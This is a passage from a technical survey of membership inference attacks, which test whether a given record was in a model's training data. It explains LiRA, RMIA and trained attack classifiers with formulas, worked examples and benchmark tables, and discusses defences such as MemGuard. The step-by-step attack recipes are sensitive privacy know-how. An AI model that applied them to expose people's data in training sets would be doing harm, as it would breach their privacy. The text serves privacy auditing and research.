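6. Compute the mean and variance of the IN list, μ_in and σ²_in, and those of the OUT list, μ_out and σ²_out.
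7. Query the target model with the record and apply φ to its confidence. Call the result s.
8. Return the ratio of two normal densities at s:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N(s; μ, σ²) = e^(−(s − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) is the height of the normal curve at s.

The attacker guesses "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold, which is the same for every record.

Training 2N models for a single record would take a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues train one set of shadow models on random halves of a dataset, arranged so that every record is in exactly half of the training sets. Each model then serves as an IN model for half of the records and an OUT model for the others. With 256 shadow models, each record gets 128 IN scores and 128 OUT scores.

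The computation of φ also needs care. When p is extremely close to 1, a computer may round 1 − p to zero. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong classes instead:

φ = log p − log( sum of the probabilities of all other classes )

The two formulas are mathematically identical, but the safer one requires the whole output vector. An attacker who can see the raw scores z that go into the softmax can instead take the true class's score and subtract the highest score among the other classes. For example, if the raw scores are 8, 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, the result is 6, while φ is 5.7. Carlini and colleagues recommend this version when raw scores are available because it is simpler to compute and works about as well.

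### One record with numbers

Suppose that, for one photograph, the OUT scores have a mean of −1 and the IN scores have a mean of 3, both with a variance of 1. On the ordinary scale, models typically give the photograph a confidence of about 0.27 if they did not train on it and 0.95 if they did. The target model's score is 3.

This score is exactly at the IN mean, so the IN density is at its peak, 0.399. It is four standard deviations above the OUT mean, so the OUT density is 0.399 × e^(−4²/2) = 0.000134. The ratio is

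Λ = 0.399 / 0.000134 = e^8 ≈ 2,981

The observed score is almost 3,000 times as probable if the photograph was a member as if it was not. The photograph is 99.97% likely to be a member if half of the candidate records are members, but about 23% likely if only one in 10,000 is.

The same numbers show how LiRA relates to the earlier attacks. When the two variances are equal, the formula simplifies to

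log Λ = (μ_in − μ_out)/σ² × (s − midpoint of the two means)

For the photograph, this is 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. The second factor is the midpoint score of Sablayrolles and colleagues, calculated on the logit scale. LiRA multiplies that score by the gap between the IN and OUT scores relative to their spread.

A second photograph might have the same means and the same observed score, but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. Its midpoint score is still 2, and subtracting the mean OUT score, as Watson and colleagues do, still gives 4. LiRA's ratio drops from 2,981 to about 2.4, because a score of 3 is quite ordinary for a model that did not train on this photograph.

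### The offline version

Online LiRA needs IN models, so the attacker must train new models after learning which record to test. In the offline version, the attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the record. The algorithm then skips the steps that produce the IN scores and fits only the OUT distribution. The score becomes

Λ_offline = 1 − Pr[Z > s], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ²_out)

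This is the probability that a model not trained on the record would score no higher than the target did. For the first photograph, the gap is four standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than that with probability about 0.000032, so the offline score is 0.99997. For the second photograph, the gap is only 1.33 standard deviations, and the offline score is 0.91.

Offline LiRA is the same kind of test as Attack R, but it uses a fitted normal curve instead of the observed losses. If the curve fits well, flagging every record that scores above 0.999 should give a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

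The offline score does not use the IN distribution. Suppose training on a third photograph barely changes its score, so that the OUT mean is −1, the IN mean is −0.5 and both variances are 1. An observed score of 3 would be very surprising whether or not the photograph was a member. The offline score is again 0.99997, but the online ratio is only 6.5, so the offline attacker would be much too sure that the photograph was a member.

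### Querying altered copies

Developers often train image models on each picture and on altered copies of it, such as ones flipped or shifted by a few pixels. These copies can also leave traces in the model, so an attacker can query the target with several of them and collect a score for each.

LiRA handles this by fitting a normal distribution with one dimension per copy. Carlini and colleagues use a spherical distribution, which gives every copy the same variance and treats the scores as uncorrelated, so the log ratios for the copies add up. If a mirrored version of the first photograph had the same means, variance and observed score as the original, the combined ratio would be e^16, or almost nine million.

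That figure probably exaggerates the evidence, because a model that is unusually confident about a picture is likely to be confident about its mirror image too. The ratio is still useful for ranking records, but the attacker shouldn't read it as literal odds. For the CIFAR-10 model, Carlini and colleagues got the same results with 18 copies of each image as with all 162 possible copies.

### RMIA and comparisons with population records

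LiRA has to estimate two means and two variances for every record, and these estimates are poor when they come from only a few shadow models. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2024) designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) to work with very few shadow models. RMIA compensates for having so few by comparing the record with many other records from the population.

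If the tested record x was not in the training set, some other record z was there in its place. RMIA therefore compares x with many possible replacements, one at a time. For each z, it estimates how much more probable the target model is if x was in the training set than if z was:

LR(x, z) = Pr(model given x) / Pr(model given z)

Bayes' rule turns this into quantities the attacker can measure:

LR(x, z) = ( Pr(x given model) / Pr(x) ) ÷ ( Pr(z given model) / Pr(z) )

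Pr(x given model) is the target's confidence on x. Pr(x) is the average confidence that models in general give x, which the attacker estimates from shadow models. Each bracket therefore measures how much more confident the target is about a record than other models are. The membership score is the share of population records z for which LR(x, z) is at least γ, which the attacker sets to 1 or more. The attacker guesses "member" if the score reaches a threshold β.

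To be unbiased, Pr(x) should average over equal numbers of IN and OUT models. Offline, the attacker has only OUT models, so RMIA fills in the missing half:

Pr(x) = ½ × ( (1 + a) × P_out + (1 − a) )

Here P_out is the average confidence on x among the OUT models, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses. The formula amounts to assuming that IN models would give x an average confidence of a × P_out + (1 − a). With a = 1, training on x has no effect on the average confidence, and with a = 0, training on x raises it to 1.

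The horse photographs show how the score works. Take a = 0.5. For the blurred photograph, P_out is 0.3, so Pr(x) is 0.475 and the target's ratio is 0.9/0.475 = 1.89. For the clear one, P_out is 0.97, so Pr(x) is 0.978 and the ratio is 0.92. Suppose the same calculation for ten population records gives

0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.97, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0

With γ = 1, the blurred photograph beats nine of the ten and scores 0.9, while the clear one beats five and scores 0.5. According to Zarifzadeh and colleagues, the expected false positive rate at γ = 1 is 1 − β, so a threshold of β = 0.9 should wrongly flag about one non-member in ten.

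Attack R would tend to reject the clear photograph as a member, because the target is less confident about it than the shadow models are. But the target is also less confident than other models about most of the population records in this example. The clear photograph is average compared with those records, so RMIA leaves its status open. Zarifzadeh and colleagues say that Attack R can wrongly reject typical members because it doesn't make this comparison with population records.

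RMIA needs fewer shadow models because it uses them only to estimate each record's average confidence, not the variance. It uses population records to determine how large a ratio must be to be unusual, and each of these takes a few queries instead of a training run. In one experiment, 2,500 population records worked almost as well as 25,000. Zarifzadeh and colleagues also tried computing the pairwise ratio directly from fitted distributions, as LiRA does. This worked as well as RMIA's version based on Bayes' rule when there were many shadow models, but worse when there were few.

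RMIA can also use altered copies of an image. The image x then beats a population record z if more than half of its copies beat z.

### Estimating a threshold and learning one

The attacks differ in what they need to know about a record, and the shadow models supply exactly that. In the table, s is the logit-scaled confidence:

| Attack | Score or rule | What the shadow models supply |
|---|---|---|
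| Loss threshold | ℓ < c | Nothing, or a value for c |
| Class threshold | p ≥ τ_y | One threshold for each class |
| Midpoint threshold | (mean IN loss + mean OUT loss)/2 − ℓ | The record's average loss among IN models and among OUT models |
| Mean subtraction | mean OUT loss − ℓ | The record's average loss among OUT models |
| Attack R | ℓ ≤ c_α | The lower end of the record's OUT losses |
| LiRA, online | IN density at s / OUT density at s | Mean and variance of the record's IN scores and of its OUT scores |
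| LiRA, offline | 1 − Pr[Z > s] | Mean and variance of the record's OUT scores |
| RMIA | Share of population records with LR(x, z) ≥ γ | Average confidence on the record and on each population record |

Some researchers think that a trained attack classifier does much the same thing as a threshold test, but less directly. Sablayrolles and colleagues argue that Shokri's attack networks essentially estimate the threshold τ implicitly. They suspect that the networks do worse than an explicit threshold because this estimate is unstable and because a network that receives raw probabilities has to learn to compute the logarithm. Ye and colleagues similarly represent Shokri's attack as a loss threshold that depends only on the class.

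This is a simplification, since an attack network sees the whole output vector and could in principle learn a rule that no loss threshold can express. But it explains why a single threshold per class can compete with a neural network trained on thousands of examples.

The line between the two families is not always clear. Zarifzadeh and colleagues compare RMIA with an attack by Bertran and colleagues that trains a regression model, without any shadow models, to predict the loss threshold for each record at a chosen false positive rate. This attack learns its thresholds from data, much as a classifier learns its boundary, but it is statistic-based under the definitions used here because its model predicts a threshold instead of classifying records as members or non-members.

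## How large the measured gap is

On one CIFAR-10 model, LiRA beat a trained attack classifier by about four percentage points in balanced accuracy, but identified 28 times as many members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Comparisons based on accuracy, most of them from before 2023, tend to show small gaps that can favour either family. Comparisons at low false positive rates show larger gaps, but mainly between attacks that judge each record separately and those that don't.

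### Neural networks against simple rules, 2020 to 2022

Song and Mittal used simple rules to attack models that other researchers had already attacked with neural networks. One rule guesses "member" whenever the model's prediction is correct. The others set a separate threshold for each class on the confidence, the entropy or the modified entropy. The table gives each attack's accuracy on a balanced test set. The network figures come from the original papers, and the rule figures are for whichever rule did best on each model.

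| Target model | Network, no defence | Best rule, no defence | Defence | Network, defended | Best rule, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 67.6% | 67.1% | Adversarial regularization | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| Texas hospital stays, first model | 63.0% | 67.8% | Adversarial regularization | 51.0% | 58.6% |
| Location check-ins | 81.1% | 78.1% | MemGuard | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Texas hospital stays, second model | 74.0% | 79.4% | MemGuard | 50.3% | 74.2% |
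| CIFAR-100 images | 67.7% | 73.7% | None tested | – | – |

Without a defence, the network did better than the rules by half a point on the model trained on shopping records and by three points on the one trained on location check-ins. The rules did better by five or six points on the other three models.

Neither side had a consistent advantage in these tests. Picking the best rule for each model slightly inflates the rules' scores, but the network scores on the location model and the second Texas model are also the best of six. On the other three models, Nasr and colleagues had the advantage of training on known members, though their averaged scoring may understate the shopping and first Texas figures.

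On the undefended version of the first Texas model, a single confidence threshold for all classes scored 64.7%, compared with 63.0% for the attack network. Using a separate threshold for each class added one to four points to the single-threshold score, with or without a defence.

*Membership-Doctor* compared the two families on more equal terms, using the same single shadow model for both across six image datasets and four architectures. The best attack was a classifier given the output vector and a bit recording whether the prediction was correct. On Place40, a set of photographs of 40 kinds of scene, it averaged 96.8% accuracy, against 96.5% for confidence thresholds and 96.4% for modified entropy. The choice of input made more difference than the choice of family. On CIFAR-100, a network scored 95.3% when given the probabilities in their original order and 97.5% when given them sorted.

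These target models had memorised their training images completely and classified only 20% to 69% of new images correctly, depending on the dataset. Almost any attack does well on such models, which leaves little room for one kind to beat the other. Neither study included an attack that compares a record's score on the target model with the same record's scores on shadow models.

### Why the networks failed on defended models

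Song and Mittal found the largest gaps on defended models, where the neural-network attacks scored about 50% and the rule-based attacks scored 58.6% to 74.2%. Both defences work by fooling an attack classifier.

Adversarial regularization, which Nasr and colleagues proposed, does this during training. At each step, the developer first trains an attack classifier to distinguish the target's training records from held-out ones. The developer then updates the target model to reduce

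prediction loss + λ × log h

where h is the membership probability the classifier gives a training record and λ sets how much weight the defence gets. The target model learns to give its training records outputs that this classifier doesn't recognise as those of members.

MemGuard, by Jia and colleagues, alters a trained model's outputs without changing the model. The developer trains an attack classifier and adds to each output vector the smallest noise that makes this classifier return 0.5, which gives no information about membership. The noise must not change which class has the highest probability, and the altered vector must still be a valid set of probabilities.

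MemGuard doesn't change the predicted class, so an attacker can still see whether the model got the record right. The rule that guesses "member" for every correct prediction scored 68.7% on the location model and 74.2% on the Texas model, both with and without MemGuard. It was the best attack on the defended Texas model, and it needs neither a shadow model nor a threshold.

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard with six neural attack classifiers. Four were "non-adaptive", meaning the attacker trained them without knowing about the defence. For the other two, the attacker knew that the developer would add noise to the model's output probabilities, but not how. One attacker rounded the probabilities to one decimal place, which didn't help when the noise was large. The other trained the classifier to withstand small changes in its input, a method that tends to generalise poorly to new records.

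Song and Mittal assume that the attacker knows the defence and applies it to the shadow models too. Their attackers had this extra knowledge as well as a simpler decision rule, so the gaps of 8 to 24 points on defended models could be due to either or both. An attacker could also train a network on the outputs of defended shadow models, but Song and Mittal compare their rules with the scores from the original papers, not with a retrained network. They recommend using the rules alongside neural networks, not instead of them.

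Attackers who adapt to a defense can recover much of the accuracy they lose to it. When *Membership-Doctor* applied MemGuard to the shadow models as well as the target model, the best attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 97.6% to 93.9%.

Adversarial regularization also gave almost no more protection than stopping ordinary training early, a weakness that was not visible in the network scores. The defence lowered the target's accuracy on new shopping records from 80.9% to 76.6%. Song and Mittal reached about the same accuracy with early stopping, and their best attack then scored 59.2%, compared with 59.5% against the defence. On the Texas data, the attack scored 59.5% with early stopping and 58.6% with the defence.

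### The 2021 comparison at low false positive rates

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and eight earlier attacks on the same models, with 256 shadow models available to each attack that uses them. The CIFAR-10 target model was about 92% accurate on new images and the CIFAR-100 target about 60%, so both generalised much better than most models in earlier studies.

Carlini and colleagues built their version of Shokri and colleagues' attack by training a network on the shadow models' raw scores and the class label. They trained the shadow models on random halves of the whole dataset, so some of the shadow models' training images were also in the target's training set. They say this makes their version slightly stronger than the original.

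In the attack of Jayaraman and colleagues, the attacker adds random noise to the record, queries the target with up to 100 noisy copies and measures how the loss changes. Carlini and colleagues ran the attack of Long and colleagues only on outliers, the 10% of records least similar to any other, and made no confident guesses about the rest.

| Attack | Uses the record's own shadow-model scores | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
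|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold (Yeom) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Loss on noisy copies (Jayaraman) | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 76.9% |
| Modified entropy by class | No | 0.1% | 1.4% | 59.5% | 77.3% |
| Attack classifier (Shokri) | No | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Mean subtraction (Watson) | Yes | 1.3% | 5.4% | 59.1% | 70.1% |
| Midpoint threshold (Sablayrolles) | Yes | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
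| Outliers only (Long) | Yes | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | Yes | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

Each target had 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 25 false alarms. At that rate, the attack classifier identifies about 75 members on CIFAR-10 and 400 on CIFAR-100, while LiRA identifies about 2,100 and 6,900. At an FPR of 0.001%, the classifier's true positive rate (TPR) rounds to zero on both datasets, while LiRA's is 2.2% on CIFAR-10 and 11.2% on CIFAR-100.

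At a low FPR, the three statistic-based attacks that ignore the record's own shadow-model scores do slightly worse than the attack classifier, so the table doesn't show that statistics beat classifiers in general. The attacks that compare the record with its own shadow-model scores do better. The midpoint threshold catches about five times as many members as the classifier, and LiRA catches four or five times as many as the midpoint threshold because of how it scales the scores and models their distributions.

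Balanced accuracy doesn't show the midpoint threshold's advantage over the attack classifier at low false positive rates. On CIFAR-100, the threshold scores 69.1% and the classifier 74.5%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the classifier. Sablayrolles and colleagues published the threshold attack in 2019, but its strength at low false positive rates only became apparent when Carlini and colleagues measured it at those rates.

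The table also omits a trained classifier that receives the record's shadow-model scores, an attack that would separate the effects of the two properties. Later attacks such as RAPID fill that gap by giving a network a calibrated loss as an input.

LiRA's designers ran the comparison, and a better-tuned attack network might have scored somewhat higher. They also chose each attack's threshold from its ROC curve on the test data, which may have affected the sizes of the gaps too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* instead finds the threshold that gives the desired FPR on each shadow model and uses the median. The actual FPR on the target can then miss its intended value, especially at very low rates.

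LiRA's lead over the other per-record attacks was also much smaller on text. On a small GPT-2 language model trained on half of WikiText-103, a collection of about a million sentences, LiRA had a TPR of 1.4% at 0.1% FPR, compared with 1.1% for mean subtraction and 1.0% for the midpoint threshold. Carlini and colleagues did not run the attack classifier on this model.

### Fine-tuned image models in 2025

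Many developers now start from a model that someone else trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) attacked such models in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. In their main experiments, they took an image model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only its last layer on the new task.

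They included two attack classifiers. One is Salem and colleagues' network, which takes the three largest probabilities. The other is a loss-trajectory attack by Liu and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Train one shadow model.
2. Distil the target into a copy that imitates its outputs, and do the same for the shadow model.
3. Save each copy after every pass through the data, and record its loss on the tested record. The sequence of losses is the record's trajectory.
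4. Train a classifier to distinguish members' trajectories from non-members' on the shadow model's side, then apply it to the target's side.

The table shows the median TPR at 0.1% FPR on CIFAR-100, over ten repeats, for three training set sizes. The loss-trajectory attack's three extra models are one shadow model and two distilled copies. The quantile regression attack, by Bertran and colleagues, predicts a threshold for each record.

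| Attack | Extra models | 8 images per class | 32 images per class | 128 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 64 | 84% | 39% | 21% |
| RMIA | 64 | 92% | 32% | 12% |
| Loss-trajectory classifier | 3 | 16% | 36% | 10% |
| Top-three classifier | 1 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Quantile regression | No shadow models | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Attack P (one loss threshold) | None | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The simplest classifier and the simplest threshold attack again perform almost equally well. With 32 images per class and an FPR of 10%, the top-three classifier identified 23% of members and Attack P identified 24%. At an FPR of 1%, both identified 3%. More shadow models would probably not have helped the classifier much, since Salem and colleagues saw no clear gain from increasing the number from one to ten.

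The loss-trajectory classifier is more competitive. It beat RMIA with 32 images per class, even though it used 3 extra models and RMIA used 64. It also beat RMIA on CIFAR-10 with 512 images per class, by 4% to 3%. At an FPR of 1%, it narrowly beat RMIA on CIFAR-100 with 64, 128 and 256 images per class. At an FPR of 0.1%, its median never exceeded LiRA's on these models.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. With 32 images per class, the loss-trajectory attack leads RMIA by only four points, while the middle half of its results spans 12 points. With eight images per class, the middle half spans 40 points, so a single run of the attack could be very misleading.

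The gap closes when none of these attacks can detect members. On PatchCamelyon, a two-class medical image dataset, LiRA identified 6% of members at 0.1% FPR when the target model was trained on 256 images per class. At 8,192 images per class, the TPRs of LiRA, RMIA and both classifier-based attacks rounded to zero.

### One shadow model against twenty

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the clearest reversals in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*. They trained each target model on 15,000 records and gave the attacker 30,000 others. LiRA and Attack R shared 20 shadow models, while the loss-trajectory classifier and mean subtraction used one each. The image targets in the table are ResNet-56 networks, and the Texas and shopping targets are simpler networks. CINIC-10 is a ten-class dataset that mixes images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

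| TPR at 0.1% FPR | Loss-trajectory classifier (1 shadow model) | Mean subtraction (1) | Attack R (20) | LiRA (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Texas hospital stays | 1.4% | 0.2% | 6.6% | 7.8% |
| Shopping records | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

The classifier ranked first on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 but clearly lost on the Texas and shopping data. Wang and colleagues repeated the image experiments with three other architectures, giving 14 combinations of data and architecture in all. At 0.1% FPR, the classifier beat LiRA in seven, lost in six and tied in one. It had the higher area under the ROC curve (AUC) in ten of the 14. Each attack took about 17 minutes of GPU time with the classifier and 580 with LiRA.

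The classifier's wins were small, and some of its losses were very large. On CIFAR-100 with a MobileNetV2 target, its AUC was 0.497, which is no better than guessing, while LiRA identified 26.0% of members. With a VGG-16 target on the same dataset, the classifier identified 3.1% and LiRA 14.0%.

LiRA probably performed well below its best in these tests. It had 20 shadow models, and Bai and colleagues found that its results kept improving until about 64. Jebreel and colleagues cite evidence that with only two, it is close to random guessing. Wang and colleagues say they used the online version, which needs shadow models trained on the tested record, but that is hard to reconcile with their description of the data, in which the attacker's 30,000 records don't overlap with the target's. The seven wins therefore show that a classifier with one shadow model can beat LiRA with 20, but not that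 it can beat LiRA at its best.

Wang and colleagues also ran the original attack of Shokri and colleagues, with ten shadow models. They don't list its AUC or TPR alongside the others, but several of their experiments show its weaknesses. They split the attacker's data into ten separate parts, so each shadow model trained on only about 1,500 records, compared with 15,000 for the target. The shadow models therefore imitate the target poorly, which puts the attack at a disadvantage unrelated to its classifier.

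One experiment used 300 deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. A model can fit such an image only by memorising it, so these members should be easy to detect. LiRA and mean subtraction detected nearly all of them over several runs. Shokri's attack did worse on them than on ordinary members, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the attack classifier's training data lacking such extreme examples. The classifier also doesn't receive other models' scores on the same image, which would reveal these members.

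### Different attacks find different members

A single score per attack also doesn't show which members the attack catches. Wang and colleagues ran each attack six times with different random seeds at an FPR of 10%. They measured the overlap between two runs of the same attack as the number of members both caught, divided by the number that at least one caught. The average overlap was below 0.4 for every attack except the single loss threshold, which involves no randomness.

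Retraining the attack classifier accounts for part of this variation. When Wang and colleagues kept the shadow models fixed and changed only the classifier, overlap rose by 8% to 12%. The random split of the data among shadow models mattered more, and it also affects LiRA.

The members caught by different attacks overlapped even less than those caught by different runs of one attack, especially at low false positive rates. So the classifier that does worse on average may still catch members that LiRA misses. Wang and colleagues combined the loss-trajectory classifier with LiRA, Attack R and mean subtraction, counting a record as a member if all six runs of any one attack flagged it. On CIFAR-100, this caught 28.0% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 4.2% for the best single attack.

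That comparison favours the combination, because it uses 24 attack runs and the single attack uses one. But most of the improvement came from combining different attacks. Requiring all six runs of the loss-trajectory classifier to agree, without the other attacks, raised its TPR only to 10.8%. An auditor who wants to find every exposed record would do better to run both families of attack than to run only the stronger one.

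### Newer attacks in both families

LiRA is still the usual benchmark. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes it as the state of the art among attacks that use shadow models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) improved on it in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*. They run an attack such as LiRA, treat the records it scores as most likely to be members as known members, and train new shadow models that include them. On MNIST, this raised LiRA's TPR at 0.001% FPR more than fivefold.

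Classifiers have improved too. In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), LT-MIA, a classifier-based attack on fine-tuned language models, reached a mean AUC of 0.908, 2.1 points above the strongest competing attack. This lead may not hold at the low false positive rates where LiRA's advantage over early classifiers was largest.

### How much the target model leaks

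The size of any gap also depends on how the developer trained the target model. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* tested only LiRA, so it can't rank the two families, but it shows how much LiRA's score can vary with training. The targets were ResNet-18 models trained on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images. For most of the models, the researchers randomly altered the training images by cropping them, mirroring them or covering part of them.

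| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 100% | 76.6% | 19.56% |
| Covering part of the image | 99.2% | 76.5% | 9.95% |
| Mirroring | 98.8% | 72.6% | 4.52% |
| Cropping | 95.8% | 84.3% | 0.73% |
| All techniques combined | 94.9% | 89.2% | 0.18% |

At an FPR of 0.1%, random guessing also gives a TPR of 0.1%. LiRA could therefore identify at most 1.8 times as many members as random guessing on the last model, but almost 200 times as many on the first. Two studies could compare the same two attacks fairly and still report very different gaps if they tested them on different models.

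Random alterations don't always protect a model this well. Carlini and colleagues also used them, and their CIFAR-10 model was about as accurate on new images as the best one here, yet LiRA caught 8.4% of its members. One likely reason is that their model still fitted its training images perfectly. Results from stopping training early are consistent with this explanation. On the model without alterations, LiRA's TPR was 18.28% at 100% training accuracy, 4.6% at 93.6% and 0.1% at 75.9%.

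Knowing the training method did not always help the attacker. Copying the developer's alterations for the shadow models made LiRA up to five times as successful when the developer used one standard set, but made the attack worse when the developer combined all the techniques. The study suggests that so much randomness prevents the shadow models from reproducing what the target was trained on.

Across more than 1,000 target models with the same architecture, the difference between training and test accuracy predicted LiRA's success better than test accuracy did. Even so, LiRA's true-positive rate varied by up to a factor of ten among models with the same accuracy difference.

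## One rule for all records and one test per record

The justification for LiRA is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best possible test between two hypotheses. A well-trained attack classifier is also a likelihood test, so the lemma is not a reason to prefer LiRA to a trained classifier. The two attacks differ mainly in their inputs. The classifier gets the target model's output, while LiRA also takes into account which record produced that output.

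### What the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees

Suppose an attacker has a score s for one record. Let p_in(s) be the probability density of that score among models that trained on the record, and p_out(s) the density among models that did not. The likelihood ratio is

LR(s) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

The lemma concerns the test that guesses "member" whenever LR(s) exceeds a cutoff c. If this test has a false positive rate (FPR) of α, then no other test based on s with an FPR of α or less has a higher true positive rate (TPR).

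A rival test has to drop some of the scores that the likelihood test flags, and it may flag others instead. The dropped scores have ratios above c, so the rival loses more than c true detections for each false alarm it avoids. The added scores have ratios below c, so it gains fewer than c true detections for each extra false alarm.

The attacker chooses c to suit the goal. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) covers an attacker who queries the model once and wants the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR. That attacker should set c to 1 and use the tested record's own two densities. An attacker who needs few false alarms sets c much higher.

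In the LiRA example, the photograph's OUT scores follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and its IN scores follow one with mean 3, both with a variance of 1. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best test flags scores above 2.09 and detects the photograph in 82% of the models that trained on it. An easier photograph might have an OUT mean of 3 and an IN mean of 4, with the same variances. Models typically give it a confidence of 0.95 without training on it and 0.98 after training on it. At the same FPR, the best test detects this photograph in only 1.8% of the models that trained on it, and by the lemma no other test using this score can do better.

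The guarantee also requires each hypothesis to specify one known distribution. The hypothesis that the target trained on this photograph doesn't do so until the attacker makes an assumption about how the developer chose the other training records. Carlini and colleagues treat those records as a random draw from the population. They must then estimate the two distributions from shadow models, and a test based on poor estimates can perform worse than a simpler one.

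The lemma also doesn't specify which observation to use. LiRA represents the target model by a single score and makes the best use of that score, but the model may contain other evidence about membership.

### A classifier estimates the same ratio

Particle physicists can simulate collisions, but they usually can't calculate how probable a particular simulated result was. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe, 2015) shows that physicists can instead train a classifier on simulated data and recover the likelihood ratio from its output. A membership attacker has a similar problem, since training shadow models produces plenty of outputs but no formula for their probability.

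The argument takes a few steps. Suppose an attack network trains on equal numbers of "in" and "out" examples. Among the examples with a particular output vector v, the share with the label "in" is

η = p_in(v) / (p_in(v) + p_out(v))

If the network returns the probability h for v, its average cross-entropy on those examples is

−η log h − (1 − η) log(1 − h)

This is smallest when h = η. Dividing the top and bottom of η by p_out(v) gives

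h(v) = LR(v) / (1 + LR(v))

A ratio of 1 therefore gives h = 0.5, a ratio of 9 gives 0.9, and a ratio of 2,981 gives 0.9997. Since h always rises with the ratio, flagging records with h above 0.9 is the same as flagging those with a ratio above 9. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the trained classifier makes the same decisions as the Neyman–Pearson likelihood-ratio test on the vector v.

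Cranmer and colleagues prove this for squared error, the loss in Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack, and note that it also holds for cross-entropy. Unequal numbers of "in" and "out" examples would change h but not the ranking of the records. The result does not hold for a classifier that returns only yes or no.

In 2018, Nasr and colleagues also described membership inference as a hypothesis test. They noted that an attacker who knew the distributions could use the likelihood ratio, and they trained a network because the attacker doesn't know them.

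Real attack networks are imperfect classifiers. According to Cranmer and colleagues, an imperfect classifier loses power, but a researcher can still control its error rate by measuring the distribution of its scores under each hypothesis. They also note that when an observation consists of many numbers, estimating the ratio of the two densities is easier than estimating each density separately. An attacker with 100-class output vectors would struggle to fit a 100-dimensional distribution, which is one reason to train a network instead. LiRA avoids this difficulty by reducing the vector to one number.

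### What pooling does to the ratio

An attack network that trains on the pooled outputs of thousands of records learns a ratio of densities averaged over those records. If q(x) is the probability of drawing record x from the population, the network estimates

pooled LR(s) = Σ q(x) p_in(s | x) / Σ q(x) p_out(s | x)

where both sums run over all records. LiRA estimates the ratio for the tested record:

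per-record LR(s, x) = p_in(s | x) / p_out(s | x)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to both the pooled and the per-record likelihood ratios. The pooled ratio gives the best test for an attacker who has only s. If the attacker also knows which record produced s, the observation is the pair (x, s). Its density is q(x) p_in(s | x) for members and q(x) p_out(s | x) for non-members. Members and non-members come from the same population, so q(x) cancels in the ratio. The best test on the pair therefore applies a single cutoff to every record's own ratio, as LiRA does.

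The two photographs show how much this can matter. Suppose half the photographs in the population are hard, like the first, and half are easy, like the second, and the target gives both a score of 3.

| | OUT scores | IN scores | Likelihood ratio at a score of 3 | Probability of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard photograph | N(−1, 1) | N(3, 1) | 2,981 | 0.9997 |
| Easy photograph | N(3, 1) | N(4, 1) | 0.61 | 0.38 |
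| Pooled | Mixture of both | Mixture of both | 1.61 | 0.62 |

The pooled classifier returns 0.62 for both photographs, which is the fraction of members among all photographs scoring 3. But the hard photograph is almost certainly a member and the easy one probably isn't, so 0.62 is too low for the first and too high for the second. More shadow models would only bring the classifier's output closer to 0.62.

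The pooled ratio is an average of the per-record ratios, weighted by how often each record gets this score when it is not in the training set. Hard photographs almost never score 3 unless the target trained on them, so their ratio of 2,981 gets very little weight. The average mostly reflects the easy photographs, which often score 3 even when the target did not train on them.

The pooled rule falls furthest behind the per-record test when false positives have to be rare. In this population, the pooled rule is a single threshold on the score. At an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 5.88 to avoid flagging too many easy non-members. It catches 1.6% of members, and 94% of those are easy photographs. At the same FPR, the per-record test catches 43% of members, nearly all of them hard photographs. Balanced accuracy differs much less, at 75% for the pooled rule and 83% for the per-record test.

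With a separate attack network for each class, each rule covers only the records of one class. This helps if difficulty varies mainly between classes, but does little if a class contains both clear and blurred photographs.

A network can also take the record itself as an input. With unlimited data, it would converge on the per-record ratio, but it would have to learn to infer each photograph's difficulty from its pixels. The quantile regression attack of Bertran and colleagues sets its thresholds roughly this way.

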